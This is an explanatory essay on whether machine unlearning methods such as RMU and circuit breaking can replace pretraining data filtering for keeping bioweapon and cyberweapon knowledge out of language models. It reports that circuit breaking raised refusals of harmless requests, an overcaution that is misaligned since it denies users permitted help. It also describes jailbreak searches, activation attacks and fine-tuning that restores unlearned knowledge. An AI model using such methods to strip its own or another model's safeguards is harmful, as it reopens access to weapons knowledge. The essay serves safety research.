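# Can machine unlearning replace pretraining data filtering in AI models that are already trained?

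## What data filtering and unlearning do to a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from its weights (or parameters), often billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, the long first run over a very large body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage in which the developer adjusts the same weights on a smaller dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Because the effects of fine-tuning aren't stored separately from the rest of the model, further fine-tuning can change any of them.

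Developers have two main ways to keep knowledge about biological, chemical or cyber weapons out of a model. Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from the training data before pretraining starts. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or a certain subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that frontier developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, increasingly filter their data. But filtering only helps models that developers have not yet trained.

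Suppose a developer finishes pretraining, tests the model, and finds that it answers expert questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer cannot simply delete those answers from the weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that one can find and delete a document in a training dataset, but not in a trained model. The developer can filter the data and pretrain again from scratch, which discards the first run, or apply a retrofit, a safeguard added after pretraining. Unlearning is the retrofit that targets the knowledge itself. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

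### The model that unlearning imitates

Unlearning was first studied as a way to protect privacy. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and the European Union's "right to be forgotten" soon supplied the standard example, in which a person asks a company to delete their records after it has trained a model on them. Discarding the model over one request seems excessive, and retraining it without the records after every request costs too much, so researchers looked for a cheaper procedure with the same result as retraining.

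Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set (the part of $D$ to be removed), and $A$ the training algorithm. Then $A(D)$ is the finished model, and $A(D \setminus F)$ is the model that the same algorithm would have produced without $F$. Under the classical definition, an unlearning procedure $U$ starts from $A(D)$ and should return a model that resembles $A(D \setminus F)$.

Training involves chance. A different random starting point, or a different shuffle of the same data, gives slightly different weights, so the definition compares probability distributions over models and not two single models. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap. In a common version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, every set $R$ of possible models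 must satisfy

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and $\delta$ allows a little slack on top. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

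To filter, the developer removes $F$ from $D$ and runs $A$ on the rest. The result, $A(D \setminus F)$, is the exact model that unlearning is supposed to imitate, so asking whether unlearning can replace filtering is the same as asking whether unlearning meets its own definition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained matched models with and without text on hazardous biology, and they offer these models as a test-bed for unlearning algorithms.

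Under this definition, a properly unlearned model should not fail every question about $F$. The retrained model may get some of them right, because the same facts appear elsewhere in the data or because it generalises from what is left. Classical unlearning removes only the additional knowledge that came from training on $F$. A model that refuses everything near the subject also departs from the retrained model, because it answers too few questions.

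This standard is hard to reach with a language model that is already trained. Exact methods that avoid full retraining exist, but Bogen and colleagues explain that they depend on a special training process, so the developer has to plan for them before pretraining. Approximate methods with proofs come mostly from older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and take a great deal of computation at the scale of language models.

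*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies a theoretical obstacle for "local" methods, which use only gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) computed on the forget set. The paper proves, for a simplified linear model, that if two models see the same datasets in a different order, running the same local method on both makes their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so they cannot both end up close to the same retrained model. The researchers also fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20% between orders. The result does not cover methods that also use data from the retain set, the part of $D$ that stays,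 as many methods for removing hazardous knowledge do. Still, no method comes with a guarantee for a language model that is already trained, so experiments are the only way to tell how close an unlearned model gets to a retrained one.

### A subject is not a list of documents

The classical definition assumes that someone can supply $F$. This is easy enough in the privacy case, where $F$ is one person's records. A developer worried about weapons has no such list, because the target is a subject and the relevant facts may be in any number of unidentified documents. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note that requests to remove facts or capabilities need not correspond to any known part of the training data.

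Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish *untraining* from *unlearning*. Untraining reverses the effect of having trained on particular examples, and its reference is the classical $A(D \setminus F)$. Unlearning treats the forget set as a sample of some concept or behaviour and tries to remove the whole concept, so its reference is $A(D \setminus F_{\text{full}})$, where $F_{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept. In their example, a model is trained on many circles and a few stars, and then two of the circles and one star are untrained. The model will probably still recognise circles, because many other circles remain in the training data, but it may no longer recognise stars. Unlearning "circles and stars" would require it to lose both. Under these definitions, privacy deletion is untraining and the removal of dangerous knowledge is unlearning.

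If the model never memorised the listed examples, untraining them correctly means changing almost nothing, while unlearning the concept behind them still requires a large change. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers listed only some of the corrupted examples.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues for reserving it for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. It would classify hazard removal as suppression or something similar, because no dataset determines where the hazard begins. Someone has to decide by policy, for example, whether the model should lose only step-by-step weapons instructions or also the chemistry behind them. The two papers use different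 labels but agree that success at one task is no evidence of success at the other. In work on hazardous knowledge, "unlearning" nearly always has the broader sense that includes hazard removal, and the rest of this discussion uses it that way.

Filtering has the boundary problem too. A perfect filter would leave $D \setminus F_{\text{full}}$, but a real one leaves $D$ minus whatever it catches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists some of the obstacles: web text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful depends on context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages also appear inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter that removes whole documents therefore discards good text along with bad. The filtered model is the best reference available, but it only approximates a model trained on $D \setminus F_{\text{full}}$.

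In practice, researchers describe the job in terms of two domains. The forget domain is the knowledge to take away and the retain domain is the knowledge to keep. Most methods that work by further training minimise a weighted sum,

$$\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r,$$

where $L_f$ falls as the model loses its grip on the forget domain, $L_r$ rises as it gets worse on the retain domain, and the weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the balance. Methods differ mainly in $L_f$. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), for example, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. The formula looks tidy, but the two domains overlap. When O'Brien and colleagues wanted to check that their models had kept benign biology, they tested high-school and college biology and left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects shared too much with the knowledge they were trying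 to remove.

Inference makes the boundary even harder to draw, because a model can work out a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". None of the examples identified this city, but afterwards the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about the local food. The clues were artificially dense, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and the ability was unreliable in smaller models and on more complicated patterns. The experiment shows that a censored fact can be inferred from scattered hints, but not that a filtered model will reconstruct a weapons protocol from textbooks, which would take a much longer chain of inference.

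*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty from the unlearning side, using Harry Potter as a safe example. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to infer it from knowing that Arthur is the father of both. The paper therefore defines "deep" unlearning through chains of supporting facts. A chain's strength is the model's confidence in its least certain fact, and the target counts as forgotten only when the model's confidence in the target and the strength of every supporting chain fall below a threshold. The method finds these chains and removes the set of facts that breaks all of them with the least loss. For the Weasleys, that means losing a family tie or two. For biology, many of the supporting facts would presumably be ordinary science from the retain domain, so deep forgetting would remove more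 of the knowledge the model is meant to keep.

### The WMDP benchmark

To measure a model's hazardous knowledge without publishing that knowledge, researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants for over $200,000 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The first version of their paper reported 4,157 questions, but the public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Most of the argument about filtering and unlearning relies on the 1,273 biology questions, called WMDP-Bio.

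Each question has four answer choices, and the model's answer is whichever letter, A, B, C or D, it assigns the highest probability. A model whose choices are unrelated to the correct answers scores about 25%, the chance level, which unlearning researchers usually treat as the goal.

Li and colleagues called the benchmark a "proxy" because its questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge, closely related to it, or one component of it. They did not ask about the dangerous knowledge directly because publishing those questions could help someone build a weapon. They also had experts flag sensitive questions, and kept 122 of these from the biology part private as a check. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge,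 though the private ones were written through the same process and may share its flaws.

Even as a sound proxy, WMDP-Bio tests only factual recall, not laboratory skill, tool use or planning. Li and colleagues say that a high score does not make a model dangerous, but they take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge. That inference is safe for a model that never saw the material but much less safe for an unlearned one, because a relearning attack (fine-tuning a model so that the missing ability comes back) may show that the unlearned model still had the knowledge.

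The benchmark is also surprisingly easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42% for the same strategy, and also found that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the set.

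O'Brien and colleagues responded with two cleaner subsets. The first drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The second keeps 1,076 questions and hides the alternatives, so the model has to rate each answer separately. Their model with unfiltered pretraining data scored 53% on the full set, with 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the rest.

A score of 40% on the full WMDP biology set could come from a model with some biology knowledge or from one without it that is good at taking tests. The usual goal of 25% may be the wrong target. The same model pretrained on strictly filtered data scored about 40% on the full set and 35% on the cleaner 868 questions, and by the classical definition, an unlearned copy should score about the same. A copy that falls all the way to 25% has lost its test-taking ability along with its biology knowledge, which looks more like disruption than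 like never having learned the material. That may be fine if the goal is only to make the model useless to an attacker, but filtering doesn't have this effect. Yoon and colleagues are right that WMDP accuracy alone measures how far a capability has been suppressed, not how closely a model matches a retrained one.

### Three views

Some researchers think unlearning is good enough, at least for models that stay on the developer's own servers, where it only has to stop users from extracting hazardous answers and costs far less than a new pretraining run. Others, including O'Brien and colleagues, think only pretraining on filtered data keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model, because a little fine-tuning restores what unlearning removed. A third view is that neither safeguard lasts, and that they differ only in how much fine-tuning it takes to give the model the knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and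 Jaggi, 2026) compares them by this measure and finds filtering harder to undo than unlearning.

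## The view that unlearning is good enough

In 2024, Li and colleagues first proposed using unlearning against weapons misuse, in the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark. Earlier work had mostly tried to erase particular facts or training examples, though a few projects had tried broader targets such as a fictional universe. Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole field of hazardous science and leave the rest of the model as it was.

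Their argument begins with the weaknesses of the alternatives. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the refusals) can bring it out. Filtering the pretraining data keeps the knowledge out of the model, so a jailbreak can't bring it out. But some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, and a customer who uploads the right documents could teach the model what the filter withheld. The company can run unlearning after pretraining and all fine-tuning, including the customer's, just before anyone uses the model, so that no later training can undo it.

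This argument seems stronger than the one about cost, because it would hold even for a developer who could easily afford to pretrain again. But it only works if the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### RMU step by step

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, and passes these to the next layer. RMU, the method Li and colleagues developed, adjusts the model's weights until hazardous text produces activations that the later layers can't use.

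The developer first picks one layer, $\ell$. RMU measures its loss only there and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to make the method practical on larger models. There is no theory for choosing $\ell$. For an earlier version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues tried the layers from the third through the last.

Next, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random vector $u$. Its entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. The same $u$ serves for the entire training run. The forget term is

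$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \right\|^2\right]$$

where $D_f$ is the set of hazardous texts, $n_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$, $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the vector of activations for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $c$ is a constant that makes the target vector long. The term shrinks as the activations on hazardous text move towards $c\,u$. If it ever reached zero, every token of every hazardous text would look the same at layer $\ell$, and the later layers would have no way to tell one pathogen from another. Li and colleagues' own explanation is about size: their experiments suggested that very large activations in the earlier layers are hard for later layers to process.

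On its own, this term would wreck the model, because the same weights also process ordinary text. The retain term therefore penalises any change on harmless text:

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $D_r$ is the set of harmless texts and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the activation vector for the same token in the frozen copy. RMU trains on the sum

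$$L = L_f + \alpha L_r,$$

with $\alpha$ setting how much the developer cares about preserving the rest of the model. To remove two subjects, the training alternates between them, one update on biology and then one on cybersecurity. The right $\alpha$ varies a lot between models. With CUT, Li and colleagues settled on 5,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7 for one with 34 billion, so a developer has to search for it each time.

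The choice of texts matters as much as the loss. For biology, the forget set consisted of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-hosting site GitHub and had a language model keep only the most relevant passages. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Training on similar texts apparently restored some of the hazardous knowledge. As a result, the training does nothing to protect the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge.

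RMU does not train on the WMDP questions, and Li and colleagues present this as a test of whether it can remove a whole subject from a model using a limited sample of text. The test is a little easier than it sounds, because the biology forget set consists of the papers that the question writers used as sources.

### What the first experiments found

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight chat models: Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects from law to physics, and conversation with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies. The scores before and after unlearning were:

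| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the 25% chance level, while scores on general knowledge fell by one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, lowered that score only to 43.8%, and it also cut the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 7.33 to 1.43.

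Overall MMLU scores dropped only slightly, but scores in some subjects dropped a lot. RMU preserved knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but it also removed introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is more than it should remove. They reported scores by subject for CUT, which lowered Yi-34B's score from 56.6% to 27.7% on virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security. A medical student would notice the loss in virology. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry at all, because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage.

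They also checked whether the model still held the knowledge in some form that its answers didn't reveal. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated jailbreak, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt so that the model complies. It broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 search steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one GPU. The gap is large, but Li and colleagues tried the jailbreak on only two prompts, one for each subject, and called the experiment qualitative.

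Researchers still compare new unlearning methods against RMU. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two small models. Its method keeps much of RMU's recipe, including general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

### Circuit breaking

A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built on RMU in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changing both the target and the training data.

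RMU drags the activations on hazardous text towards one arbitrary point. Circuit breaking has no destination. It only requires the new activations to point in a different direction from the original ones, using the loss

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r_{\text{new}} \cdot r_{\text{old}}}{\|r_{\text{new}}\|\,\|r_{\text{old}}\|}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the activation vectors for the same text in the original model and in the model under training. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the $\max$ stops the training from pushing any further. The reasoning is that whatever made the old direction useful for a harmful answer is gone once the new one is perpendicular to it. The developer no longer has to tune the constant $c$, which Zou and colleagues found laborious. When they tried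 RMU's loss in their own set-up, the training failed to converge.

A retain term much like RMU's keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values. During training, the coefficient on the harmful-text term falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$ while the coefficient on the harmless-text term rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$. Zou and colleagues also left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights on top of them.

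Li and colleagues used scientific papers to define a subject. Zou and colleagues had a broader aim, so they used examples of many kinds of harmful replies, from fraud to threats, to make the model break down partway through producing one. Circuit breaking in its original form is therefore a defence against harmful output in general. It becomes an unlearning method for biology when the developer uses biology papers as the harmful text instead.

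On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. However, the models refused more harmless requests (the rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for the Llama model), and Zou and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations.

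### The practical case

The most obvious advantage of both methods is that they work on a model that already exists. Circuit breaking took Zou and colleagues 150 training steps, or 20 minutes on a single GPU. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 GPUs just to filter the data for their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and this was less than 1% of the computation that went into training them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining a model with billions of parameters computationally infeasible and describes unlearning as the main response to that problem. "Infeasible" is too strong, since O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several such models, but it fairly describes the situation of a developer that finds a problem in a much larger model a month before release.

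Defenders of unlearning also argue that it needs fewer labelled documents than filtering. A filter must classify every document in the pretraining data, which may number hundreds of millions, and any hazardous document it misses stays in. An unlearning method needs only enough examples to represent the subject. The WMDP forget set for biology has 24,453 documents, less than 0.01% of a corpus of 300 million documents.

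These figures overstate the difference in labelling effort, because nobody labels a whole corpus by hand. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from the same 24,453 documents, and a search for those terms cleared about 92% of the pretraining data. They then trained a classifier to check the remaining documents, using about 198,000 examples labelled by experts or by a language model. Only the more precise version of the filter needed these labelled examples, which were roughly eight times as numerous as the documents in the forget set. The stricter version had no classifier and removed everything the search flagged.

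Unlearning can also miss material. RMU trains the model to scramble its activations when a text resembles the forget set, so the model in effect learns a classifier, which may miss topics that the forget set doesn't represent. Zou and colleagues found something similar when they trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm. Each worked well on its own category, but its protection against the others depended largely on how close they were to its training examples. Circuit breakers trained on broad categories, such as illegal activities, carried over to other harms better than those trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

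A stronger argument is that with unlearning, the developer can measure the result, change a setting and try again before release. Li and colleagues chose their settings this way, running the method many times on the same model, scoring each attempt on WMDP and MMLU, and keeping the best compromise. A developer who filters has to fix the boundary in advance, and learns only after the pretraining run, when most of the money is gone, whether the filter missed something or the model pieced together a hazardous ability from harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict and a looser filter that differed only in the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens, and they still had to train the last stage separately for each.

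The weak point is that the developer can correct only what the test detects. A developer who keeps adjusting RMU until WMDP-Bio falls to 30% knows that the model no longer answers those questions, but not whether it has lost the knowledge behind them. If a model can stop answering without losing the knowledge, repeated tuning against the benchmark will tend to favour settings that merely block the answers. Filtering gives feedback later, but a low score after filtering is safer to trust.

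Another benefit of unlearning is that the developer ends up with two models. It can offer the unlearned one to the public and the original to people it has vetted, such as virologists and security professionals. Li and colleagues thought this important for biology and cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest doing something similar with a filtered model by letting trusted users connect it to a database of the sensitive material, since it can still use documents in its prompt. This is probably good enough for looking up facts, but a model that was never trained on a field may not reason about it as well as one that was.

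### Unlearning and filtering against users who can only send prompts

All of this would matter little if unlearning worked much worse than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They applied circuit breaking, using activations from six layers, to the model they had pretrained on unfiltered data, and compared the result with models of the same size and design that they had pretrained on filtered data. They also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist it.

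Circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well against people who can only send prompts. Both had similarly minor effects on general knowledge. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that models can't easily guess from the answer options. Filtering did slightly better when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, a test on which the filtered models scored at chance. Under attack, circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 solved example questions, and filtering did better on average against an automated search for text that would draw out the answers.

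Circuit breaking's small lead on the multiple-choice questions may just mean that the model got worse at taking tests, but that does not matter to a developer who only cares about what users can get out of the model. On this evidence, such a developer would have gained very little by pretraining again.

Circuit breaking did more than filtering to stop models from using information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, because a model can use a fact in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the filtered models mostly lost the ability to use the abstracts. This matters for products that let a model search the web, where an attacker can supply the missing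 text. O'Brien and colleagues downplay the danger, reasoning that someone who can find a paper can also read it without the model's help. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for a task that requires combining many papers.

### What the view needs to be true

The main condition for this view is that nobody outside the company trains the model after the unlearning. Li and colleagues wrote that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. They ran CUT on a 7-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They considered this outside the problem they set out to solve, because a company that keeps its weights can always unlearn as the final step. For open-weight models, they claimed only that unlearning stops people from misusing the model as downloaded, and they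 left relearning to future work. O'Brien and colleagues later found that fine-tuning undid circuit breaking far sooner than it undid filtering.

The condition also applies to the company's own updates. If it later fine-tunes the unlearned model, for example to improve its coding, it has to check whether the knowledge has come back and perhaps unlearn it again. This is a real possibility, since Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse current methods. Repeating the procedure takes only 20 minutes, so this is manageable as long as the company remembers to do it and its tests are good enough to show when unlearning has failed.

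The view also assumes that blocking the answers is enough to stop a person who has only a prompt box. Shankar and colleagues disagree. They think that suppressing a model's outputs will stop casual attempts but not someone who searches systematically for prompts that work, and they argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which none of the methods in their survey achieves. The results of O'Brien and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging, since circuit breaking held up against their prompt attacks about as well as filtering did, but they tried only a few attacks. The strongest result against circuit breaking is in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), where every attack succeeded, but those attacks altered the model's numerical input directly, which requires more access than a prompt box gives.

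The developer must also be able to accept the model losing knowledge of related subjects. Losing much of virology may be acceptable for a general-purpose assistant, but it may not be for a model that a company sells to hospitals or vaccine researchers. That company would have to keep the original model running for those customers and verify who they are.

Finally, the view is about closed models, but all of these experiments used open-weight ones, because researchers need the weights to try the methods. The largest that Li and colleagues tested were Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, and the matched comparison with filtering used 6.9-billion-parameter models that had not been trained as chat assistants. The closed models of 2026 are far more capable. They have more biology knowledge before unlearning and can reason at length about what remains afterward, so the same drop in WMDP scores may not give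 the same protection.

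## The view that only a new pretraining run keeps a model ignorant

The case for filtering the data and pretraining again is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further after unlearning.

The argument starts from how much more pretraining changes a model than unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models went through about 131,000 pretraining updates, each of which used some 4 million tokens and could adjust every weight. A model learns virology in the same run and the same weights as grammar and cookery, and nothing in the process keeps them apart. RMU, applied after pretraining, edits three layers, and Zou and colleagues ran circuit breaking for 150 steps. On this view, such a short run can't find and reverse everything that pretraining built, so the model mostly learns to suppress the knowledge.

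In 2023, Jain and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal change, which they called a "wrapper", on top of a model's capabilities. They said that this makes the capabilities themselves seem to have changed, but that a little more fine-tuning on a task that needs them brings them back. O'Brien and colleagues quote this passage at the head of their paper. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford take much the same view in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They write that pretraining gives a model capabilities almost indiscriminately, and that later training turns these into a form people can use. They don't think the finished network is organised in a way that would let anyone cut one capability out.

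Harmless fine-tuning should affect filtered and unlearned models differently. Training on text with no dangerous biology in it can't teach a filtered model facts that it never read, but it might weaken an unlearned model's suppression enough to bring back what the model still knows.

### How O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents, and then on a 50-billion-token mixture. Half of the mixture was web text, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for the filtered models' lack of it to be noticeable.

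The first stage of their filter searches for key terms from the WMDP papers. The language model that extracted the terms also rechecked the list to confirm that each one pointed to biological risk on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document with at least two of them.

This search caught 98% of the hazardous test documents, but once the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The proportion of false alarms was probably much higher in the real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web.

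The second stage is a small classifier that recovers some of these harmless documents. Nearly all the WMDP documents used to train it are scientific papers, but on the web the same knowledge could appear in a lecture transcript, an exam or a news article. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms, and they added about 75,000 web documents labelled by another language model. They set the classifier cautiously, so it rejects a document if any part scores above about 1% for hazardous content.

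The strong filter, which uses only the search, removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. The weak filter, which has the classifier review the flagged part of the final mixture, removed 4.96% of the documents in that mixture. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model for which they used the classifier throughout and raised its threshold from 1% to 50%, which removed 0.94% of the web documents. By the classifier's estimate, then, about nine in ten of the web documents that the strong filter removed were more likely harmless than hazardous.

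The over-filtering did surprisingly little damage. The table below compares the unfiltered model with four filtered ones. The second and third columns give accuracy on the two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio, and the last gives the average across four general benchmarks.

| Filter on web text / on final mixture | Cleaner questions (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | General benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
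| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Search / search (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Search / search and classifier (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Search and classifier / search and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Search and classifier / search | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

The filtered models differ by only a point or two, which may be chance, so I wouldn't rank them on these numbers. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

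A low score could also mean that the filter had removed the multiple-choice exams that teach a model the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model probably scored low because it didn't know the biology.

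Using both filtering stages throughout took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. More than two-thirds of the 0.83% went into preparing the classifier, mostly having language models write and label its examples. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the training computation. A developer with a finished model also needs a new pretraining run, which here took about five days on 128 GPUs for each model. The contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000, and these models are small by current standards.

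### What fine-tuning did to the filtered models

The main attack trained each model on two passes through the WMDP papers about hazardous biology, a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The question writers had drawn on these papers, so the attack trained the models on the test's source material. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones, and averaged the results. They list ten earlier studies that attacked models of at least a billion parameters in this way. The longest of those attacks lasted 3,000 steps and used one example per step.

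After only a minor amount of this training, the model unlearned with circuit breaking was back at the unfiltered model's level, and adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking did not prevent this. The filtered models also improved on WMDP-Bio, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after all 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as an advantage of more than an order of magnitude over existing safeguards. That figure is a lower bound, because the attack ended before the filtered models had caught up.

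On the cleaner questions, though, an attacker had only eight or nine points to recover. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores about 65% on those questions, far above even the unfiltered model. The attacks may therefore be weak evidence of how hard it would be to restore the knowledge of a model that was expert in biology.

O'Brien and colleagues' benign fine-tuning experiment tests the wrapper argument more directly. It repeats the attack with the same settings but replaces the biology papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking again quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. WikiText could hardly have taught the unlearned model the answers to WMDP-Bio in that time, so the model must have known most of them already. This seems to me the best evidence for the whole view, and it doesn't depend on how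 many steps count as a serious attack.

A company with no interest in weapons could also remove the safeguard by accident. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and one that did this to an unlearned model might not notice that the safeguard was gone before passing the model on.

Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better than filtering on the multiple-choice version of one tampering test. The attacker altered the model's internal activations while it was answering, instead of training it. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when they could see all four answers, but failed when they had to rate each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for taking multiple-choice tests.

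Filtering and circuit breaking can work together. Circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to prompts with solved examples and to the attack on activations, but added little or no resistance to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also removed its protection against hazardous text in the prompt.

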